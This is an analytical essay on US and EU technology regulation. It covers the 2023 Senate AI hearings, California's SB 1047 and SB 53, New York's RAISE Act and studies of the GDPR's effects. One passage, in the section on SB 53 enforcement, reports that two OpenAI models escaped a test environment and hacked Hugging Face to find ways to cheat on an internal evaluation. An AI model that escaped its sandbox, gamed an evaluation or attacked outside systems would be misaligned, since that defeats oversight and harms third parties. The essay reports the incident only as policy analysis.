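In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee began holding hearings on how Congress should regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee and worked closely with its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. Executives, professors and former employees of AI companies testified, so the transcripts are a good place to check whether people who call AI unstoppable also say regulation could easily kill it.

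Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, concludes that industry witnesses presented AI both as inevitable and as "fragile enough to require highly limited and permissive governance". At least one witness fits this description well. But the senators who called AI unstoppable were asking for rules, and the best-known executive who warned against slowing the industry also proposed that the government license it.

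### How Leach read the hearings

The six hearings included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The first three covered AI rules in general, and the other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme, and wrote memos about the understandings of AI that participants shared.

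Two older works guided Leach. Langdon Winner argued that people's beliefs about progress can keep them from examining the harm a new technology does. Steven Lukes argued that power can work by shaping what people think their own interests are. Leach was therefore looking for widely shared ideas that serve the industry. She gives representative examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how often inevitability came up or how often somebody disputed it.

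Leach found three shared understandings, one of which is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was building tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. Leach argues that senators repeated such hopes without that qualification. She also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worked on AI safety. He put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, which by her calculation is 222 times the value of the whole US stock market in mid-2025.

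The second understanding is that AI is inevitable. The third is what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building AI that carries American values and that the American way to govern it is with a light touch. The fragility claim appears mostly under nationalism, as a worry about innovation and the country's lead, and has no category of its own.

Her figures for the industry's share of the witnesses are inconsistent. In the abstract she writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and in the main text she counts ten of sixteen witnesses as industry. Her appendix lists all 21 witnesses and places only eight (38 per cent) solely in the technology industry. Five more have mixed or former ties to it, and counting them would bring the total to 13 (62 per cent).

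That is close to ten in sixteen, but the five include some of the industry's critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded AI companies, told the senators not to settle for the big companies' promise that they could be trusted. Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern neural networks, wanted governments to stop companies from making more large models available for anyone to download. Industry was the largest group at the hearings, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

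### Nvidia makes both claims

William Dally is the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI developers use. He told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" (*Oversight of A.I*, 2025, the official transcript). He argued that developers had published their algorithms widely, that anyone could send software around the world at the press of a button, and that no country or company controlled a chokepoint.

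Later in the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked how anyone could police a dangerous model that was easy to carry around once trained. Dally replied that governments could regulate how people use models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because "if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else". He immediately added that the United States should be careful that its regulatory climate did not drive the best people abroad.

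Dally made both the inevitability claim and the fragility claim in the same answer. His versions of the two claims are consistent, though Leach counts the pairing among the contradictions in the testimony. In the model from the first section, Dally was claiming that *m*, the fraction of lost work that moves abroad, is close to 1, so a strict rule would cut the American share without changing the worldwide timetable. His argument needed evidence about *m*, and he offered little.

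The evidence he did offer was mostly about copying models. He pointed out that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive. This is a good reason to think that nobody can recall a model once it gets out, as the US government discovered with encryption software. It is much less relevant to whether developers facing a strict rule in California could train the next frontier model in another country.

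Two other witnesses distinguished training a model from copying one. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said at the same hearing that a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, was expensive to create and relatively easy to regulate, because there would be one or two or ten of them. He thought the hard case was a cheap open-source model that did only four things well, one of which could help somebody make a virus. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2023, Bengio said that training a leading model cost about $100 million, but adapting one that a company had already released cost very little. He concluded that governments should act before release, while very few companies could build such models.

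The witnesses also disagreed about chips, which bear directly on *m*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the July hearing that the United States should secure its supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to stored models. He said this would give the country enough "breathing room" to set rigorous standards for its own companies without losing its lead. A government can make it harder for foreign rivals to pick up the work by controlling what they can buy, so *m* is partly a policy choice.

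Dally denied that chips gave anyone this kind of control. Companies in Asia and Europe also made chips that could run AI, he said, and customers who couldn't buy American ones would switch. Programmers would then write software for the new chips, and leadership of the field would move with them. This is at least a specific mechanism, unlike the genie metaphor. But he also said American systems might currently be the most efficient and the easiest to use, so customers who switched would presumably be worse off for a while.

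Both men had a commercial interest in their answers. Export controls threatened Nvidia's sales, and the previous October the government had begun blocking the company from selling some of its best chips to China. Anthropic buys chips and stood to gain if foreign competitors could not buy them.

Smith then addressed the argument that a buyer refused by one company will find another. He accepted that this might be true but said Microsoft should still turn down some sales, because he didn't want to look back in retirement and excuse something bad by saying that somebody else would have done it. For him, the decision to refuse a sale doesn't depend only on *m*, which determines what the refusal achieves.

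### Senators who called AI unstoppable and wanted rules

Leach's other example of the genie comes from Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the transcript of the first hearing, Booker says, "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". This sounds like an argument against trying to regulate AI only when read alone. Booker had just compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and had said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do little or nothing. He next asked how to form an AI agency.

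Marcus accepted the metaphor but not its conclusion. He replied that there were more genies to come from more bottles, such as machines that could substantially improve themselves. This seems a better description than Booker's or Dally's, because the release of one system is irreversible but that doesn't make the next one inevitable.

Blumenthal also made both claims in a single speech. Opening the July hearing, he called AI "an inexorable flow of development" and said that rules must avoid stifling innovation. In the same speech, he proposed licences for companies doing high-risk development, independent testing, and legal limits on some uses. He treated inexorable development as a reason for Congress to act urgently, and wanted it to write the law in a way that protected innovation.

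He was more pessimistic about a pause. Leach quotes him telling people who wanted one, "I don't think it's going to happen", because AI was a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. This is a weak argument that a pause is impossible, since Congress could make rules. It makes more sense as a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes.

Leach goes further and argues that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not slow or meaningfully shape AI by law. Blumenthal's own proposals make this hard to believe. By September he and Hawley had published a framework that included the licences, an independent oversight body and liability for AI companies. "And make no mistake, there will be regulation," he told that month's hearing, adding that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Congress has not passed the framework, and the federal regulation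 Blumenthal presented as certain in 2023 did not arrive, though the technology he also presented as certain did.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, asked senators to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable", because lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist. He wanted bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. None of these bans would stop AI in general, so a senator could agree with Booker that AI can't be stopped and still vote for all of them. Leach leaves Hartzog out of her discussion of inevitability, although he makes much the same argument. His testimony also shows that the idea was less widely shared than her title suggests.

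### Warnings about innovation

The warnings at the hearings that regulation could harm AI were mostly mild. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI and none for the technology itself, so that Congress could reduce the risks "without hindering innovation". John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that Congress might regulate AI enthusiastically, without understanding it, and hurt the technology. He also asked them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, and to suggest rules with both possibilities in mind.

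Altman gave the clearest version of the claim. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an AI agency, he said it might slow American industry so much that China or another country made faster progress, and it might put burdens on small companies that only a firm like OpenAI could handle. Marcus added that large companies might capture the agency and use it to keep small ones out.

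Leach quotes Altman on small companies as an example of free-market rhetoric. But in the same hearing, Altman told Kennedy that he would create an agency that licensed AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also thought the United States could lead in setting international standards, given its power over the companies and the small number of competitive chips. Someone who believed AI was unstoppable would have no reason to propose these measures.

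Leach concedes that Altman never explicitly calls AI inevitable, but says he assumes it when he contrasts releasing systems gradually with building a very powerful one in secret. Altman drew that contrast to explain why OpenAI released its products in stages. He did assume that OpenAI would keep building AI, as most chief executives would assume about their product, but that is much weaker than the claim that governments could not prevent it.

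Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter that had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Montgomery wasn't sure that a pause was practical. Altman thought a deadline was the wrong approach because it left open what would happen after six months. He preferred audits and safety tests that a model had to pass. Yet he expected that developers would at some point find something they didn't understand, and would then "need to take a pause". Both witnesses were objecting to one specific proposal, and Altman's answer assumes that a company can stop when it has reason to.

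Russell rejected the premise behind the warnings, telling the July hearing that there was no real trade-off between safety and innovation because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. This argument is a little too simple, because a safety test takes time and money even when the product passes, and a small company may not have much of either. But an industry can meet a costly rule and stay in business, as carmakers did when they had to fit catalytic converters.

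Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". The companies may have been sincere, or they may have seen little risk in asking because no bill was close to passing. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and Smith were urging a hands-off approach by May 2025, when they testified to another Senate committee.

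### Did the words make a difference?

Leach argues more broadly that industry created these ways of talking about AI and that senators then adopted them. The dates of the statements support this less than her presentation suggests. She quotes Dally on the genie and then says Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in May and Dally in September. Durbin called AI's potential "enormous" in an opening statement, before any witness had testified.

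Senators could have picked up the ideas elsewhere. Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned earlier meetings with Altman, and companies had been promoting AI widely for months. Leach may well be right about where the language came from, but the transcripts are not enough to settle the question.

A close reading of the hearings cannot show that the language affected what Congress did. The hearings ended without votes on any bill, and the senators who talked most about inevitability were among those pushing hardest for a law. Congress had also failed to pass rules for social media. Hawley complained in July that there was endless talk about the big technology companies but no meaningful legislation on the Senate floor, and he wondered whether the leaders of either party would act. If Congress rarely regulates technology companies, its failure to regulate AI may have little to do with how people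 described AI.

A study of either claim's influence could compare legislators who accepted it with similar ones who didn't, and see how each group later voted on the same bill. Even then, a legislator who already opposed the bill might have adopted the claim to justify that position.

### Inevitability in other texts

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also argues that three very different political camps treat the path of AI as predetermined, and that this narrows the debate to extreme options. The paper compares one manifesto from each camp. For people worried about human extinction, it uses a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. For accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, it uses the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. For critics of AI's present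 harms, it uses the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

I don't want to put much weight on three documents, and even these fit the argument unevenly.

MIRI calls for an international halt or strict limits, which implies that AI development can be stopped. It forecasts catastrophe only if somebody builds superintelligence. Andreessen names stagnation and regulatory overreach as enemies, so his manifesto is closer to the claim that regulation could easily kill AI. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, DAIR does not treat AI as inevitable and thinks communities can refuse it. They do find fatalism among some other critics, but it is about reform. Those critics think AI's harms are so deeply embedded that governing it is futile, a version of Hirschman's futility thesis held by people who dislike the technology.

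Governments have talked in the same way. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it, all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded from this that the state must lead and intervene.

Bareis and Katzenbach also suggest that such language locks countries in, because investments must produce returns and promises must be kept. If so, calling AI inevitable helps make it inevitable, much as believing in a race can start one. This is plausible, but showing it would take evidence about budgets and decisions as well as the wording of strategies.

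Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a 2023 study by Bakiner with a larger sample, 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The respondents disagreed with one another, and with lawmakers, about how far law can or should guide technology. The consensus that Leach found may be partly due to how few people a subcommittee can invite.

### Does calling something inevitable change minds?

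Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people come to like what they expect to happen. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people before the 2000 US presidential election and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. Supporters of both parties rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him, but people without a party did not. A second experiment with 203 students, about a possible change in tuition fees, gave similar results.

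This suggests that the inevitability claim could soften opposition to AI, particularly among people who care about the outcome. Two later papers qualify this. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared attitudes just before and just after three changes took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more once it was in force than in the days before, when they already knew it was coming. A forecast of superintelligence may therefore do less to reconcile people to AI than the arrival of AI in their workplace.

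Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told some participants that a restriction on their freedom would definitely take effect and others that there was a small chance it wouldn't. The first group tended to accept the restriction, while the second tended to resent it. If people react to AI the same way, telling them that it is almost unstoppable could strengthen opposition.

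None of these experiments used a message about AI, and none tested the fragility claim. The events in them were also close and specific, unlike "AI". An experiment on the policy debate would need to show each claim to a separate group, then ask people whether they support a given rule and whether they think it would work. Without the second question, a fall in support could mean either that people had come to like AI or that they had stopped believing the rule would work.

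Opinion polls have the same problem. Many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI. Years of hearing that AI is unstoppable have evidently not removed that worry, though it might otherwise have been stronger. People who worry about AI may also believe that nobody can slow it down.

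## California's frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California came close to enacting the first binding safety rules for frontier models in the United States. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. The Assembly passed it in August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed Wiener's lighter bill, SB 53. Opponents of SB 1047 made specific predictions about its effects, which readers can compare with its text.

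### What SB 1047 required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on extra data, was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

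Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with any trade secrets removed. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, for example from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from certain crimes that a model committed with little supervision. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to undergo an outside compliance audit every year and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

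SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a violation that hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that only just qualified, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. But the bill didn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model. In that respect it was milder than the federal licensing Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023, although his company, OpenAI, opposed the bill.

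Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were stricter. In May 2024 a coalition of trade groups (SIIA, 2024) objected to a draft that required developers to determine that a model was safe before they began training it. Wiener later added the $100 million minimum. On 2 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that competitors could get confidential safety reports through public records requests. The final text has no perjury clause and exempts the reports from disclosure. Legislators also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", which the journalist Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, describes as an even lower standard.

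Some opponents criticized outdated versions of the bill. In a letter to the Assembly on 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association attacked a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities (NVCA 2024). Those words are not in the final bill, and they don't match the standard Andreessen Horowitz had quoted four days earlier.

### Would it have ended open-weight releases?

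The computer scientist Li (2024) predicted in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might delete. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned of a de facto ban on open-source AI. Meta, which publishes the Llama open-weight models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

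The final text doesn't support the prediction about the kill switch. The shutdown duty applied to training and to models "controlled by a developer", and a developer does not control a copy that someone else has downloaded. Gary Marcus, who had testified at the Senate hearings, made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li. Andreessen Horowitz did find a gap in the early August draft, which the final wording closed. By the firm's reading, the draft exempted modified copies outside the developer's control but not unmodified ones.

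The critics had a stronger argument about open-weight models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor altered copies posed an unreasonable risk, and to account in their tests for changes people might make after training, such as removing safeguards. A company can watch for such changes and cut off a customer if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. The bill might therefore have allowed a closed release but prohibited an open release of a model that was dangerous without its safeguards.

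That would have been a serious restriction, but it would have applied to few models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that the bill would not have applied to the Llama models that Meta released in July 2024. The law professor Mark Lemley, in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but left a significant burden. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that depend on open software, shared the bill's goals and asked for changes. Their response seems more accurate than predictions that the bill would end open-weight AI.

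### Would it have hurt start-ups?

Li thought the bill would most harm universities, the public sector and "little tech". Wiener replied that it didn't apply to start-ups, because they don't spend $100 million on training a model. Andreessen Horowitz called this threshold largely meaningless, since several start-ups had already raised more than that to pay for training.

However, the $100 million referred to the computing power for one model, and a start-up may spread its funding over several models, failed experiments and salaries. Andreessen Horowitz also cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as evidence that the bill would soon cover many firms, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the three models had been trained from scratch. The firm compared the bill's threshold to old export controls on supercomputers, which would now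 apply to a smartphone. This would be a good objection to a limit on operations alone, but the bill also set a minimum in dollars, so developers could do more computing before the rules applied as prices fell.

The bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one, and they could probably also afford legal advice. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but worried about what would happen if governments funded universities much more generously. She also objected that developers can't predict every misuse of a model, but the bill required only reasonable care against a short list of catastrophes, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

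Small companies had more reason to worry about their suppliers. Andreessen Horowitz noted that a start-up building on another company's model could suddenly lose access if the state forced a shutdown. The bill's final text let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against a developer, so this could have happened, but neither side estimated how often it would.

### Would companies have left California?

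OpenAI (2024) made the strongest prediction about relocation, the movement of a regulated activity to a place with looser rules. In a letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, it wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". NVCA expected developers to move to other states or countries, and added that even a slight migration could reduce California's tax revenue.

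Wiener called this a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). He wrote in his longer reply to the investors, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. A laboratory could avoid the bill only by giving up business in the fifth-largest economy in the world.

The bill's text is less clear on this than either side suggested, and only a court could have settled the question. The text defines a developer as anyone who trains a covered model and never mentions location. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. The fraction of lost work that moves elsewhere, *m*, would have been low if Wiener was right, because a company would have gained almost nothing by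 moving to Texas, but it could have been much higher if Andreessen Horowitz was right.

Andreessen Horowitz also listed companies that had left California, including Tesla, which moved its headquarters to Texas. Tesla announced that move in 2021, well before SB 1047, so it is evidence that firms leave California but not that an AI safety law would make them leave. Wiener's counterexample was San Francisco, where the AI boom happened after people had declared the city's technology industry finished and named Miami and Austin as its successors.

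In its letter, NVCA raises all three of Hirschman's objections, arguing that the bill would not better protect Californians, could undermine federal safety work, and would hamstring American progress. The first and third objections are compatible if the dangerous work moves elsewhere, so NVCA's case depends heavily on its prediction about relocation. NVCA supports that prediction with figures on the size of California's industry, which show how much the state could lose but not how likely that loss was.

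Some companies that expected to come under the bill were less alarmed. Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Yoshua Bengio argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would help innovation in the long run by encouraging safety research. Wiener used the fragility claim to argue for regulation, warning that an AI disaster could destroy public trust and with it the industry's "license to experiment".

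### The veto

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill differed from the investors' reasons for opposing it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but did not predict that any would leave. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

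The first objection suggests a law that covers more models, and the second suggests one that regulates uses. Wiener complained that the message criticised his bill both for not going far enough and for going too far (Senator Wiener's office). Newsom mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but he also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said a California-only law might well be warranted. He then asked Li and other researchers to help him work out what to do next.

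### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applied its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53. The table compares SB 53 with the vetoed SB 1047. Its information on the definition of catastrophic risk and the penalties comes from *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Skadden, 2025), and its information on reporting deadlines comes from *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

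| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
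| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the law firm O’Melveny notes that it requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally. (An estimate discussed later, in connection with China, is that such laws add about 1 per cent to the cost of training.)

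The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after winning amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its duties begin in January 2027, so its effects can't be judged yet.

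### Did SB 53 drive anyone away?

OpenAI's warnings had softened before SB 53 passed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating federal and European requirements, and said it already intended to sign a European code with similar rules. This complaint about compliance costs is more plausible than a forecast that the state's engineers will leave.

The biggest companies stayed in California. In 2026 Borretti wrote that both leading AI companies were still in San Francisco. A month after Newsom signed SB 53, the California Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI had promised to remain in the state. The state obtained this promise while negotiating over the company's restructuring, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have chosen freely.

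Investors also stayed. NVCA counted $31 billion of venture funding for more than 850 Californian AI start-ups in roughly the first seven months of 2024. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic alone raised $30 billion. AI investment was booming everywhere, so these figures don't show that the law did no harm, but a law that was killing the industry should have had some visible effect on them.

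This record is strong evidence against the claim that a state safety law like SB 53 would wreck Californian AI, but it is little evidence about what SB 1047 would have done. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow plans that several of them already had, so *c*, the fraction of work that a rule removes, was probably close to zero. In that case nothing would move, whether *m* was high or low. A law with audits and a ban on some releases would have been a real test. Lobbying also helped make SB 53 mild, which makes warnings about regulation harder to judge, much as the extra year from the EPA does for Iacocca's warning about car production.

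The prediction about open-weight models is also untested, because SB 53 has no shutdown duty and no ban on releases. California-based Nvidia began releasing its open-weight Nemotron 3 models in December 2025. Meta had argued strongly for open weights in 2024, but it kept its Muse Spark model closed at launch in April 2026. If SB 1047 had been in force, the bill's opponents could have blamed it for Meta's decision.

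### Enforcement and the Hugging Face hack

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate on its own for long periods, though it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune (2026)). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The dispute also exposes a problem with the law's design, since fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones.

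A more serious case followed in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that companies generally have to report a loss of control only when it leads to injuries or damage.

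SB 1047 might well have covered it. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of a model's controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether that last condition was met, but it required only an increase in risk, so the state would not have had to wait for an injury. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

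In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had made the same point about small companies when it argued for fewer rules. The current revenue threshold exempts small companies, so the risk to them depends on whether legislators extend the new duties to companies below it.

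OpenAI also said that the safeguards it added after the hack took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When its upcoming Astra model reached a level of hacking ability that OpenAI had defined as critical, the company paused some internal work until it had better security. SB 53 had not required the safeguards or the pause. Wiener had warned that an accident could hurt the industry more than a safety law would. His warning seems more plausible after these events than it did in 2024, although OpenAI recovered quickly enough to keep developing Astra.

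The California Attorney General's office said that it had opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November it sued, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the accusations of public nuisance and deceptive safety claims, grounds for a lawsuit that long predate any AI law. Wiener had told the investors in 2024 that developers already faced this kind of liability and that his bill would add relatively little to it.

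## Europe's data and AI rules

The European Union's rules demand more of technology companies than California's SB 53 does. Economists have had years to measure the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and governs how organisations collect and use personal data. Their research provides the strongest evidence that digital regulation can damage digital business, and critics of the EU's newer AI Act often cite the GDPR's effects.

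### Apps after the GDPR

The GDPR applies to any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. App developers need users' consent for much of what they do with data. Regulators can fine a violator up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Before GDPR took effect, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter. Around the time it took effect, the figure jumped to 600,000, and by the end of 2018 the store had almost a third fewer apps than a year earlier. Quarterly launches of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

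The apps that vanished had only about 3 per cent of the market, so few people can have missed them. Janßen and colleagues think the greater loss was the apps that developers never launched. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly law would deter only the unsuccessful ones, and people would use new apps about as much as before. If nobody can predict success, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of successful ones. New apps' share of use fell by 45.3 per cent, nearly as much as their number. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell somewhat less, by 40 per cent, so developers may have had a little foresight. The economists estimated from these figures that consumers would eventually get 32 per cent less benefit from apps.

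It is hard to show that the GDPR caused all this, because the law affected developers everywhere and left no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six distant countries, including India, Japan and Israel, the average share ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. Either the GDPR drove out Japanese and Indian apps about as fast as European ones, or something else was causing apps to disappear. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that without a control group the study probably overestimates the law's effect on exits.

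Janßen and colleagues do have evidence beyond the timing. Of the apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location, 29.7 per cent left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of apps that asked for none. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already built.

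The GDPR almost certainly drove some apps off the market, though perhaps not a third of them. The fall in new apps is harder to interpret because it began before the law took effect and continued long afterwards. New Android apps fell from roughly 200,000 a quarter to 100,000 by late 2018, and then to about 60,000 in 2020. The law raised costs mainly once, so the later decline suggests that the app market was also maturing. The 32 per cent estimate is based on the assumption that the law caused the whole 47.2 per cent fall.

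The estimate also leaves out privacy, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. The share of new apps that asked for a sensitive permission fell from about half before the GDPR to about 44 per cent afterwards, although part of that decline continued an older trend. If an app that sold its users' locations disappeared, the estimate includes the loss of the app but not the gain in privacy.

Industry revenue may be the most informative evidence on the fragility claim. The app business grew quickly even as many small products disappeared. Users' spending on apps for Apple and Google phones worldwide rose from $43.6 billion in 2016 to $83.6 billion in 2019, and advertising revenue more than doubled.

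### Venture investment

Studies of investment have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States. This removes the effect of a worldwide slump that hits both places, leaving only the extra fall in Europe. The early version of the paper found 17.6 per cent fewer European deals and 39.6 per cent less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*.

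The later version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, added the rest of the world as a second comparison group. The economists' summary, published by Competition Policy International, describes data from 2014 to 2019, including a year and a half under the GDPR. European deals again fell in number and size. The effects were strongest for newer companies, data-dependent companies, and companies that sell to consumers. The effects were much weaker between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when it took effect.

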